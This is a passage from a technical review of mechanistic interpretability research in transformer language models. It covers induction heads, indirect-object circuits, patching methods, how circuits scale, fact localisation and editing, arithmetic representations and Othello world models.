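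2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches the keys of tokens that came after an "Ada", so the head attends to "Lovelace".
3. The head copies "Lovelace" into the residual stream, which raises its score as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the second step needs the output of the first. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with random ones. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score.

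"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads might produce most in-context learning in models of any size. In-context learning here means that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones. The researchers measured it as the loss (prediction error) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a model with losses of 2.6 and 3.0 scores −0.4. Among the 34 transformers they studied, those with more than one layer acquired most of this ability in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too.

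When Olsson and colleagues (2022) removed induction heads from small models without MLPs, in-context learning declined. They rated that evidence as strong and causal, but rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational. The mathematical theory is even further from large models. For a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of them account for the induction head's appearance.

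### Indirect object identification

The Mary-and-John task is known as indirect object identification, or IOI. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the indirect object is Mary. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's preference by the logit difference, where a logit is a token's score before softmax:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of sentences. The right name's probability averaged only 49% because other words can also follow "to".

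A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that carry out roughly these steps.

| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals a repetition |
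| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to "went" and gives a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | Final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover (3 heads) | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Final "to" | Mostly inactive unless the name movers are missing |

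The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more. The induction heads therefore help to locate the first "John", rather than playing their usual role of predicting that "went" will follow the second.

The explanation also predicts that the model can make errors if an extra sentence mentions Mary again, because both names then occur twice and the procedure fails. GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23% of cases with such a sentence, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

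### Activation patching on one example

To find out whether a particular head matters, researchers can copy its output between two runs. Take head 9.9, the head numbered 9 in layer 9, with made-up logit differences:

1. Run "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and save the head's output at the last token. The logit difference is 3.5.
2. Run the same text with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. The right answer is now "John", and the difference is −3.5.
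3. Run the second text again, but replace the head's output at the last token with the saved one. The difference rises to −1.4.

By Gidi and colleagues' recovery measure, the patch recovers 2.1/7, or 30%, of the change. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applied this procedure to 30 real pairs of sentences. The largest recoveries came from heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, the three that Wang and colleagues had identified as name movers. Head 10.7, one of their negative name movers, had a strong negative effect. The search took about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

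This measures a head's total effect, including any effect it has through later heads. Wang and colleagues also wanted to know which heads feed which, so they introduced path patching, which changes only chosen routes. Suppose x is the input to a later component B, and x includes the output of head A. To patch only the direct connection, researchers give B the input

x − A(first text) + A(second text)

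and leave A's output unchanged everywhere else. By working backwards from the logits in this way, Wang and colleagues found the name movers first, then the S-inhibition heads that shape their queries, and then the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads.

Results also depend on what replaces a head's output. Setting it to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. Wang and colleagues therefore used the average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names.

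Even a careful search can miss components. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. The final circuit of 26 heads achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when they removed certain sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit leaves out something important. It also omits the MLPs, without which the model can't do the task. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the researchers again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

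### Faster searches

An early automated method, ACDC, tests connections between components one at a time. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that it needed about five hours on a high-end graphics card to find the circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component at once. If a is a component's output, then

estimated effect = (a in the other run − a in this run) · gradient

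where the gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with each entry of a. If patching would change a by (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient is (3, 1), the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. This takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass to compute the gradients, however many components the model has. In the same comparison, two methods of this type took less than ten seconds.

The estimate is exact only if the logit difference changes linearly with a. A refinement called EAP-IG reduces the error by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradients with coefficients from a method for tracing a prediction back through the network. It compares the results with real patching in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters.

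Fast methods can still lose important heads. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) report that attribution patching drops the S-inhibition heads when it has to keep the circuit very small. They therefore use it only to narrow the search, then apply a slower, more accurate method. The combined approach was 46% faster than the baselines. The missing heads were easy to notice because Wang and colleagues had already found them by hand, but most behaviours of a 70-billion-parameter model have no known circuit to compare against.

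### The same circuits across model sizes and training

EAP-IG let Tigges and colleagues look for circuits at many points in training. They studied Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, using four simple tasks: IOI, gendered pronouns, subject-verb agreement, and ending a range of years with a later year. At each point they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

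The heads emerged at similar points in training across model sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion. Learning speed did not keep increasing with model size. On IOI, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned at about the same rate as the one with 160 million.

The steps of the IOI circuit also stayed the same. The researchers scored each step by patching the heads they expected to be responsible, then dividing the effect by the effect of patching every head that could have contributed. If patching the expected heads causes a 1.2-point drop and patching all the possible contributors causes a 2-point drop, the score is 60%. The scores were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the final step. They remained stable through training once the circuit had formed.

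The individual heads changed much more. In Pythia 160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly lost that function at 30 billion, but the model could still do the task using other heads. The 160M circuit had no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models. As mentioned earlier, larger models tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. These correlations are hard to interpret because models of different sizes also differ in other ways. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a correlation of 0.96 across five models between a circuit's relative size and the share of its connections that recurred across sets of inputs, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01.

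Tigges and colleagues provide good evidence that one algorithm can persist over an 18-fold range of model sizes. But their case is a favourable one, because the models share their data and design, and the tasks had to be easy enough for small models. The researchers expect that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

Later comparisons between model families give mixed results. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model has to continue the pattern. The circuit found in Gemma 2 9B reappeared with small variations in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. By contrast, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that three models of about 1 billion active parameters, with different architectures, used different circuits for tasks that combine several steps. According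 to the paper, if the same were true at 70 billion parameters, a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4. This is an extrapolation, but Tigges and colleagues are similarly cautious about harder tasks.

### Multiple-choice answers in a 70-billion-parameter model

Some behaviours don't exist in small models, so researchers have to look for the circuits behind them in large ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with a letter. On MMLU, the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing gives, while the 70-billion version scored 68%. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters, the 7-billion version reached 32%. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the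 ability to match an answer to its letter.

The researchers first calculated each component's direct contribution to the letter scores by multiplying its output by the model's output matrix, which needs no extra runs of the model. Of about 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) provided 80% of the total positive contribution. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

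Two types of head perform much of the computation. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the last token to the text of the correct answer and move information about it to that position. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching label and raise its score. Some other heads attend to all the letters equally, and some mostly attend to one fixed letter.

The researchers only partly understood the correct letter heads. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance, and suspected that these dimensions represented a label's place in the list, such as "second item". When they tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what it represents must be specific to the usual letters. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly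 and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

In the patching experiments, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. They described their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". They examined mainly the end of the circuit, so they learned little about how Chinchilla works out which answer is correct.

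Later research has moved to smaller open models that can do the task. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that layer 24 was decisive for Olmo 7B Instruct's choice of answer. So the ability doesn't require 70 billion parameters, which supports a suggestion by Lieberum and colleagues that the smaller Chinchilla models had been trained on too few multiple-choice questions. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes recent work that also supports the idea that models track an option's place in the list. In that work, a model first identifies the place and then looks up the symbol. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports heads that attend mainly to the content of the options, and describes them as closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads.

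*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports a much clearer causal result in Llama 70B. The researchers gave the model a list followed by a request, such as to find the fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers attended from the last token to the matching item. The researchers then copied only the queries of these heads into a prompt with a different list and a request for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then preferred the fruit in the new list.

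Blocking 79 of these "filter heads", about 1.5% of the total, cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5% on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. Accuracy was 99.6% after blocking 79 random heads and 89.8% after blocking the heads identified for counting tasks. This is another circuit that depends on the form of the prompt. When the request came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect, and the model had mostly marked the matching items already while processing them.

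### Whether induction heads account for in-context learning

Induction heads are the best test of whether a circuit that exists in larger models also explains their behaviour. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) examined 12 decoders with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. All of them had induction heads, whose scores on repeated random tokens were about as high in large models as in small ones.

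The researchers compared them with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt lists pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", the task is to give opposites. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

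Some heads score highly on both measures, so removing induction heads can also remove function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy (performance on a task after ten examples) only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads caused a large drop. The two types mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between their effects widened with model size.

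Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the heads. They selected function vector heads for their effect on few-shot tasks, but induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing only reduces the function vector heads' advantage. But the selection method was the same at every model size, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew.

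On Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as size increased. The result therefore doesn't refute their claim on that measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three more models. Much of the disagreement thus comes from using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

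Larger models can depend less on a few heads, even on tasks that consist of repeating a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads it found in three Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy on its artificial sequences fell to chance in the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models but stayed somewhat above chance in the 3-billion model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models, which reduced the benefit they gained from repetition by between 3.6% and 63.7%. The smallest losses were in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 Large. Five heads are 3.5% of the total in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 Large, so these losses may be small partly because a smaller share of the heads was removed.

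### Architecture or scale

Most researchers expect circuits to become more spread out as models grow. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the design of the attention block matters more than size. The study compares Pythia, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. In that design, several query heads share one set of keys and values. If there are r query heads for each key-value head, head i computes

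output(i) = softmax(Q(i) K(g)ᵀ / √d) V(g), with g = i/r rounded down

where d is the width of a head. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads per layer, so r = 6. Heads 0 to 5 share one set of keys and values, and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and removed them in order until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took.

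| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts known to all three models in the family | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At about 1.5 billion parameters, induction took 22 removals in Pythia and six in Qwen, while shared facts took 50 in Pythia and one in Qwen. The two models differed much less on indirect object identification (IOI).

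However, the removals aren't equivalent. Removing one key-value head in Qwen2.5 1.5B disables six query heads, so six removals could disable up to 36, more than the 22 in Pythia. A fairer comparison would intervene on each query head separately, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does by patching a head's output after it has been computed from the shared keys and values. This difference can't fully explain the gap on facts, because one removal would still disable only six query heads, compared with 50.

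The results on facts have a different weakness. In the 1.5-billion and 7-billion Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer, for both facts and IOI. Setting its values to zero removes half of the first layer's attention in the smaller model and a quarter in the larger one, and every later layer depends on what the first one computes. The model may therefore have failed at everything, not just at recalling facts. In the 1.5-billion model, the IOI logit difference fell from 1.37 to −1.03. If the intervention had only removed information about which name was correct, we would expect a value near zero. Venkatesh showed that removing random heads from middle layers was harmless, but reported no test of how well the damaged models predict ordinary text. This objection applies less to the induction result, because the heads with the strongest induction attention in Qwen2.5 1.5B are around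 layers 14 to 20.

The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. For facts, the prompts differed too, because Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions. The "shared" facts were common only to models within a family, with 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen. The paper is also inconsistent about how many removals Qwen2.5 0.5B needs for factual recall. One passage gives eight, but another passage and the results table give one.

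Venkatesh's conclusion that Pythia 160M has no working induction circuit is also doubtful. Tigges and colleagues found induction heads in that model's IOI circuit, and in Venkatesh's test the model's best head placed 67% of its attention on the right token. Head counts for standard attention also vary widely with the method. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing just three or four heads disrupts induction in each of three models of similar size, including Pythia 1B.

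Architecture probably affects how a circuit is arranged. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found all five induction heads in a single layer of a small model whose heads all read from one compressed vector. But grouped-query attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values, doesn't guarantee a compact circuit. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traced how hints in a prompt sway the answers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and found that the heads responsible were much more spread out in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the smaller models. To separate the effect of sharing keys and values from that of scale, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, with and without sharing.

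## Stored facts, arithmetic and world state

The circuit for indirect object identification takes its answer from the prompt. Models also have to recall facts that aren't in the prompt, such as the capital of Ireland, and work out things the prompt only implies, such as a sum or the positions of the pieces in a game. Researchers first described how this works in BERT, early GPT models and small networks trained on a single task. The structures they found may also appear in large decoders, but with a different form or algorithm.

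### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Between its two matrices, an MLP computes a long vector whose entries researchers call neurons. BERT Base has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They raised one neuron at a time from zero to its usual value w and followed the probability P of the right answer:

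score = w × (average slope of P between 0 and w) = P(w) − P(0)

If changing the neuron from its usual value to zero lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.30 to 0.20, the neuron's score is 0.10. The researchers kept only neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the same fact, to screen out those that respond to the wording.

This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the cut-off until the average was between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by only 1.5%. Rewriting the output weights of about four neurons replaced one fact with another in 34.4% of attempts, while the same change to random neurons never worked.

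### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in a decoder, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save every hidden state. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors of "Space Needle", so that the probability of "Seattle" falls.
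3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved hidden states, and measure how much of the probability returns.

The noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the subject's last token ("Needle", or its final piece) brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

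To test this, they built an editing method called ROME. It treats an MLP's second matrix W as a memory that turns a key vector k, which stands for the subject, into a value vector containing the subject's properties. Leaving out a correction for how often different keys occur, the edit that stores a new value v is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The edited matrix W′ maps k to v, and its output for any key at right angles to k stays the same. The edit succeeded 99.8% of the time on one standard set of facts.

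BERT's knowledge neurons were near the top of the network, while the decisive states in GPT-2 XL were about a third of the way up. Some of this difference comes from where the researchers looked. Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, where BERT outputs its answer, while Meng and colleagues examined every position. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) makes a fairer comparison by applying one method to a multilingual BERT and a multilingual GPT. It reports that the neurons were mainly in the final layers of the encoder but in the early, middle and final layers of the decoder, so the concentration in the top layers doesn't seem to carry over to the decoder.

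### Whether location predicts where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found little link between where tracing locates a stored fact and where editing it works. The study used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter decoder with 28 layers, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change, but edits within that range still worked. At layer 6, the tracing results had a slight negative correlation with editing success (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

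ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and much of the variance probably comes from that one layer. But the high scores also weaken the original argument that facts are stored in the middle layers, because a successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there if edits at most other layers succeed too.

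The result holds in larger models. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. In all three, editing the same layer for every fact worked nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. The largest gaps were on a set of biographies, where Gemma 3 12B scored 0.85 with the fixed layer, 0.93 with the best layer for each fact and 0.68 with the layer selected by causal tracing.

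There are exceptions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text over several steps by filling in masked tokens, as BERT does. The layers that tracing picked out closely matched the best layers for editing in LLaDA (a correlation of 0.98) but not in Dream (0.33).

An edit's location may affect how thoroughly it works more than whether it works at all. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) restricted edits in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to the components that look up a fact. These edits made the old answer harder to recover with different prompts than edits placed by other methods did, and the models relearned it more slowly or not at all. Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on the original prompt, so the two results are compatible.

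### Facts or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't grammatically plural but tends to occur with plural nouns. Zeroing such neurons changed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect forms in at most 5.2% of cases. The researchers concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

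They also found that ROME's edits were narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Llama 2 7B had similar problems, although nearly all the edits succeeded on their original wording. The Rome example can be explained even if the edit changed a fact, because a model could store the two directions of a fact separately, and the edit targeted only one. The toothache example is harder to explain if the edit changed a fact and not just an association between words.

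In larger decoders, it is also less clear that each fact has its own neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording of a fact and calculated

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

If the wordings of a fact yield 20 neurons in total and three recur, the consistency is 0.15. All three search methods classed 42% of facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, compared with 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. With a different cut-off, the figures were 53%, 70% and 70%, so there is stronger evidence for a rise from GPT-2 to Llama than for a rise between the two Llama models. Even the facts classed as consistent had an average consistency below 0.2 in Llama 3 8B.

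The inconsistency also affected editing. When Yuheng Chen and colleagues erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama 3 8B, the effect on other wordings was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings raised this to 0.40, but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports an even less favourable result in a small decoder. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons in one layer raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points, though the test used only 20 prompts. Many of the same neurons recurred for unrelated facts, and the paper interprets them as routing neurons that push the output towards function words. This interpretation may not apply to BERT, where facts about different relations shared almost no neurons, and the paper leaves the question open. *On Relation-Specific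 Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) supports a middle position for decoders. It finds neurons tied to a type of fact, such as a person's birthplace, but their effects add up gradually and some serve several unrelated types.

### Fact recall in newer decoders

Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL links factual recall to early or middle MLPs at the subject's last token, a pattern that holds in only some other decoders. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing in 17 decoders, using 100 facts for each. They found the pattern in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, however, restoring the outputs of early attention blocks had a larger effect than restoring MLP outputs.

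However, the tests on Qwen did not all agree. Severing the same attention blocks during the patching experiment hardly reduced the effect. The researchers concluded that severing had not suppressed attention enough, and a further test that zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers supported the role of attention. Qwen's sharing of keys and values between heads can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Llama 3.2 1B shares them too.

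Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found that a single neuron can strongly affect a model's recall of facts about one person or place. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they looked for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to the name across different prompts. In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. The neuron for Barack Obama also responded to misspellings of his name. When they multiplied its activation by −3, the model's score on facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a selective effect of this kind.

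The researchers also replaced the name in each question with "X" and activated the neuron there. The right answer was then among the top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for someone else. They tested only questions the model could already answer and neurons that had passed the first test. They also chose the intervention strength separately for each name. The causal evidence was weaker in the other six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

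These neurons identify a person or place and don't each store a single fact, so they differ from BERT's knowledge neurons. They may also be compatible with early attention playing a large role in Qwen, since attention could combine the pieces of a name before a neuron responds to it.

Large decoders contain components with a selective effect on recalling facts. The original claim, that each fact depends on a few neurons in the top layers, has not transferred well, and the order of steps that Meng and colleagues proposed seems to depend on the model family. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited facts in Gemma 2 2B with a method that changes several layers at once, because earlier studies had reported that facts are spread across layers. Training a model as an assistant seems to matter less. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the locations important for judging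 whether statements were true were almost the same in Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training.

### Modular addition on a circle

The best-understood arithmetic algorithm comes from a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. For modulus p, the number a has the angle

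A = 360° × k × a / p

where k is a whole number that sets how fast the numbers go round. If b has the angle B, the network combines the two with the standard formulas

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

With p = 12 and k = 1, the number 9 is at 270°, where the cosine and sine are (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, where they are (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. Each hour spans 30°, so the answer is 2.

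To choose an output, the network can score each candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87, so a little noise could cause an error. The network therefore uses several circles with different values of k. On a circle with k = 5, each hour is a step of 150°, so the neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and 1 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, 0 and 4, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.13 to 1.

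### Addition in pretrained models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model also has to represent the size of the sum. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises earlier findings on how models do this. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that MLPs approximate the size of the answer using slowly repeating patterns, while attention layers use quickly repeating ones for modular arithmetic, such as working out the last digit.

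Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the representation of a number as a helix, like a number line wound into a spiral. The distance along the axis gives the number's size and, if each turn covers ten numbers, the angle gives its last digit. For 36 + 59, the angles are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the angle for 5. The distances along the axis add up to 95. *Close enough?* reports their finding that models build a helix for the sum from those of the two numbers, and that the helices have a causal role in addition.

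Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic without Algorithms* that models rely on a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic. On this account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. For example, one neuron might respond when the sum is in the nineties and another when it ends in 5, so that together they can give 95 the highest score even though no single neuron adds the numbers.

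Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They replaced the model's MLPs with an approximation made of more interpretable features and found two parallel paths. One path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimates the sum as near 92. The other uses a "lookup table" feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. The only number between 88 and 96 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together determine the answer without a separate step for carrying the 1. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1.

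The lookup feature also works outside explicit sums. It was active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but it is only one example. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

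| Account | How the model gets the last digit | How it gets the size |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating patterns | Quickly repeating patterns in attention layers | Slowly repeating patterns in MLPs |
| Helix | Angle around the axis | Distance along the axis |
| Bag of heuristics | Neurons for particular endings | Neurons for particular ranges |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lookup features for pairs of endings | Features for approximate values |

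All four accounts involve information about both the last digit and the approximate size, but they conflict over how the model combines the two numbers. Adding angles applies one operation to every pair of digits, whereas heuristics and lookup features treat different pairs as separate cases. Disabling a lookup feature should therefore affect only sums whose last digits match that feature, while damaging the circle should affect all sums. The Haiku experiment fits the lookup account, but its method may favour that result because it describes the MLPs with features that are each active on only a few inputs. Many such features together could also approximate a rotation, in which case the accounts would describe one mechanism at different levels of detail.

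*Close enough?* describes work by Wen and colleagues in which errors on ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. The two paths in Haiku don't need such a signal to add 36 and 59, so a mechanism for two-digit sums may not extend to longer ones.

Pretrained models therefore also have the toy network's circular representation, with an added component for size. There is much less evidence that they use its full algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts. Months are a standard example of these, and a network trained only on modular addition would be expected to add the angles on a 12-month circle directly instead.

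Some of the difference probably comes from the training task. Fu and colleagues also trained models from scratch on ordinary addition. When the tokenizer split long numbers into several tokens, the model had to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations appeared. When each number was a single token, the model could use other strategies, and whether circular representations appeared depended on the optimizer.

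### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and those discs then change colour. Predicting legal moves from a list of earlier ones therefore requires information about the whole board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on such lists, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained nonlinear probes that could read what was on each square from the model's hidden states.

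To test whether the model used this information, they altered a hidden state until the probe's output for one square changed. The resulting board had a different set of legal moves. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

Linear probes did poorly at first because the researchers had labelled the squares black, white or empty, while the model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so a probe for colour has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. With the squares labelled "mine", "yours" or empty instead, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly perfect linear probes in the deeper layers, and successful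 ones even in a one-layer version of the model.

The new labels also made the intervention simpler. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed a square by adding a single vector at each layer:

x′ = x + αp

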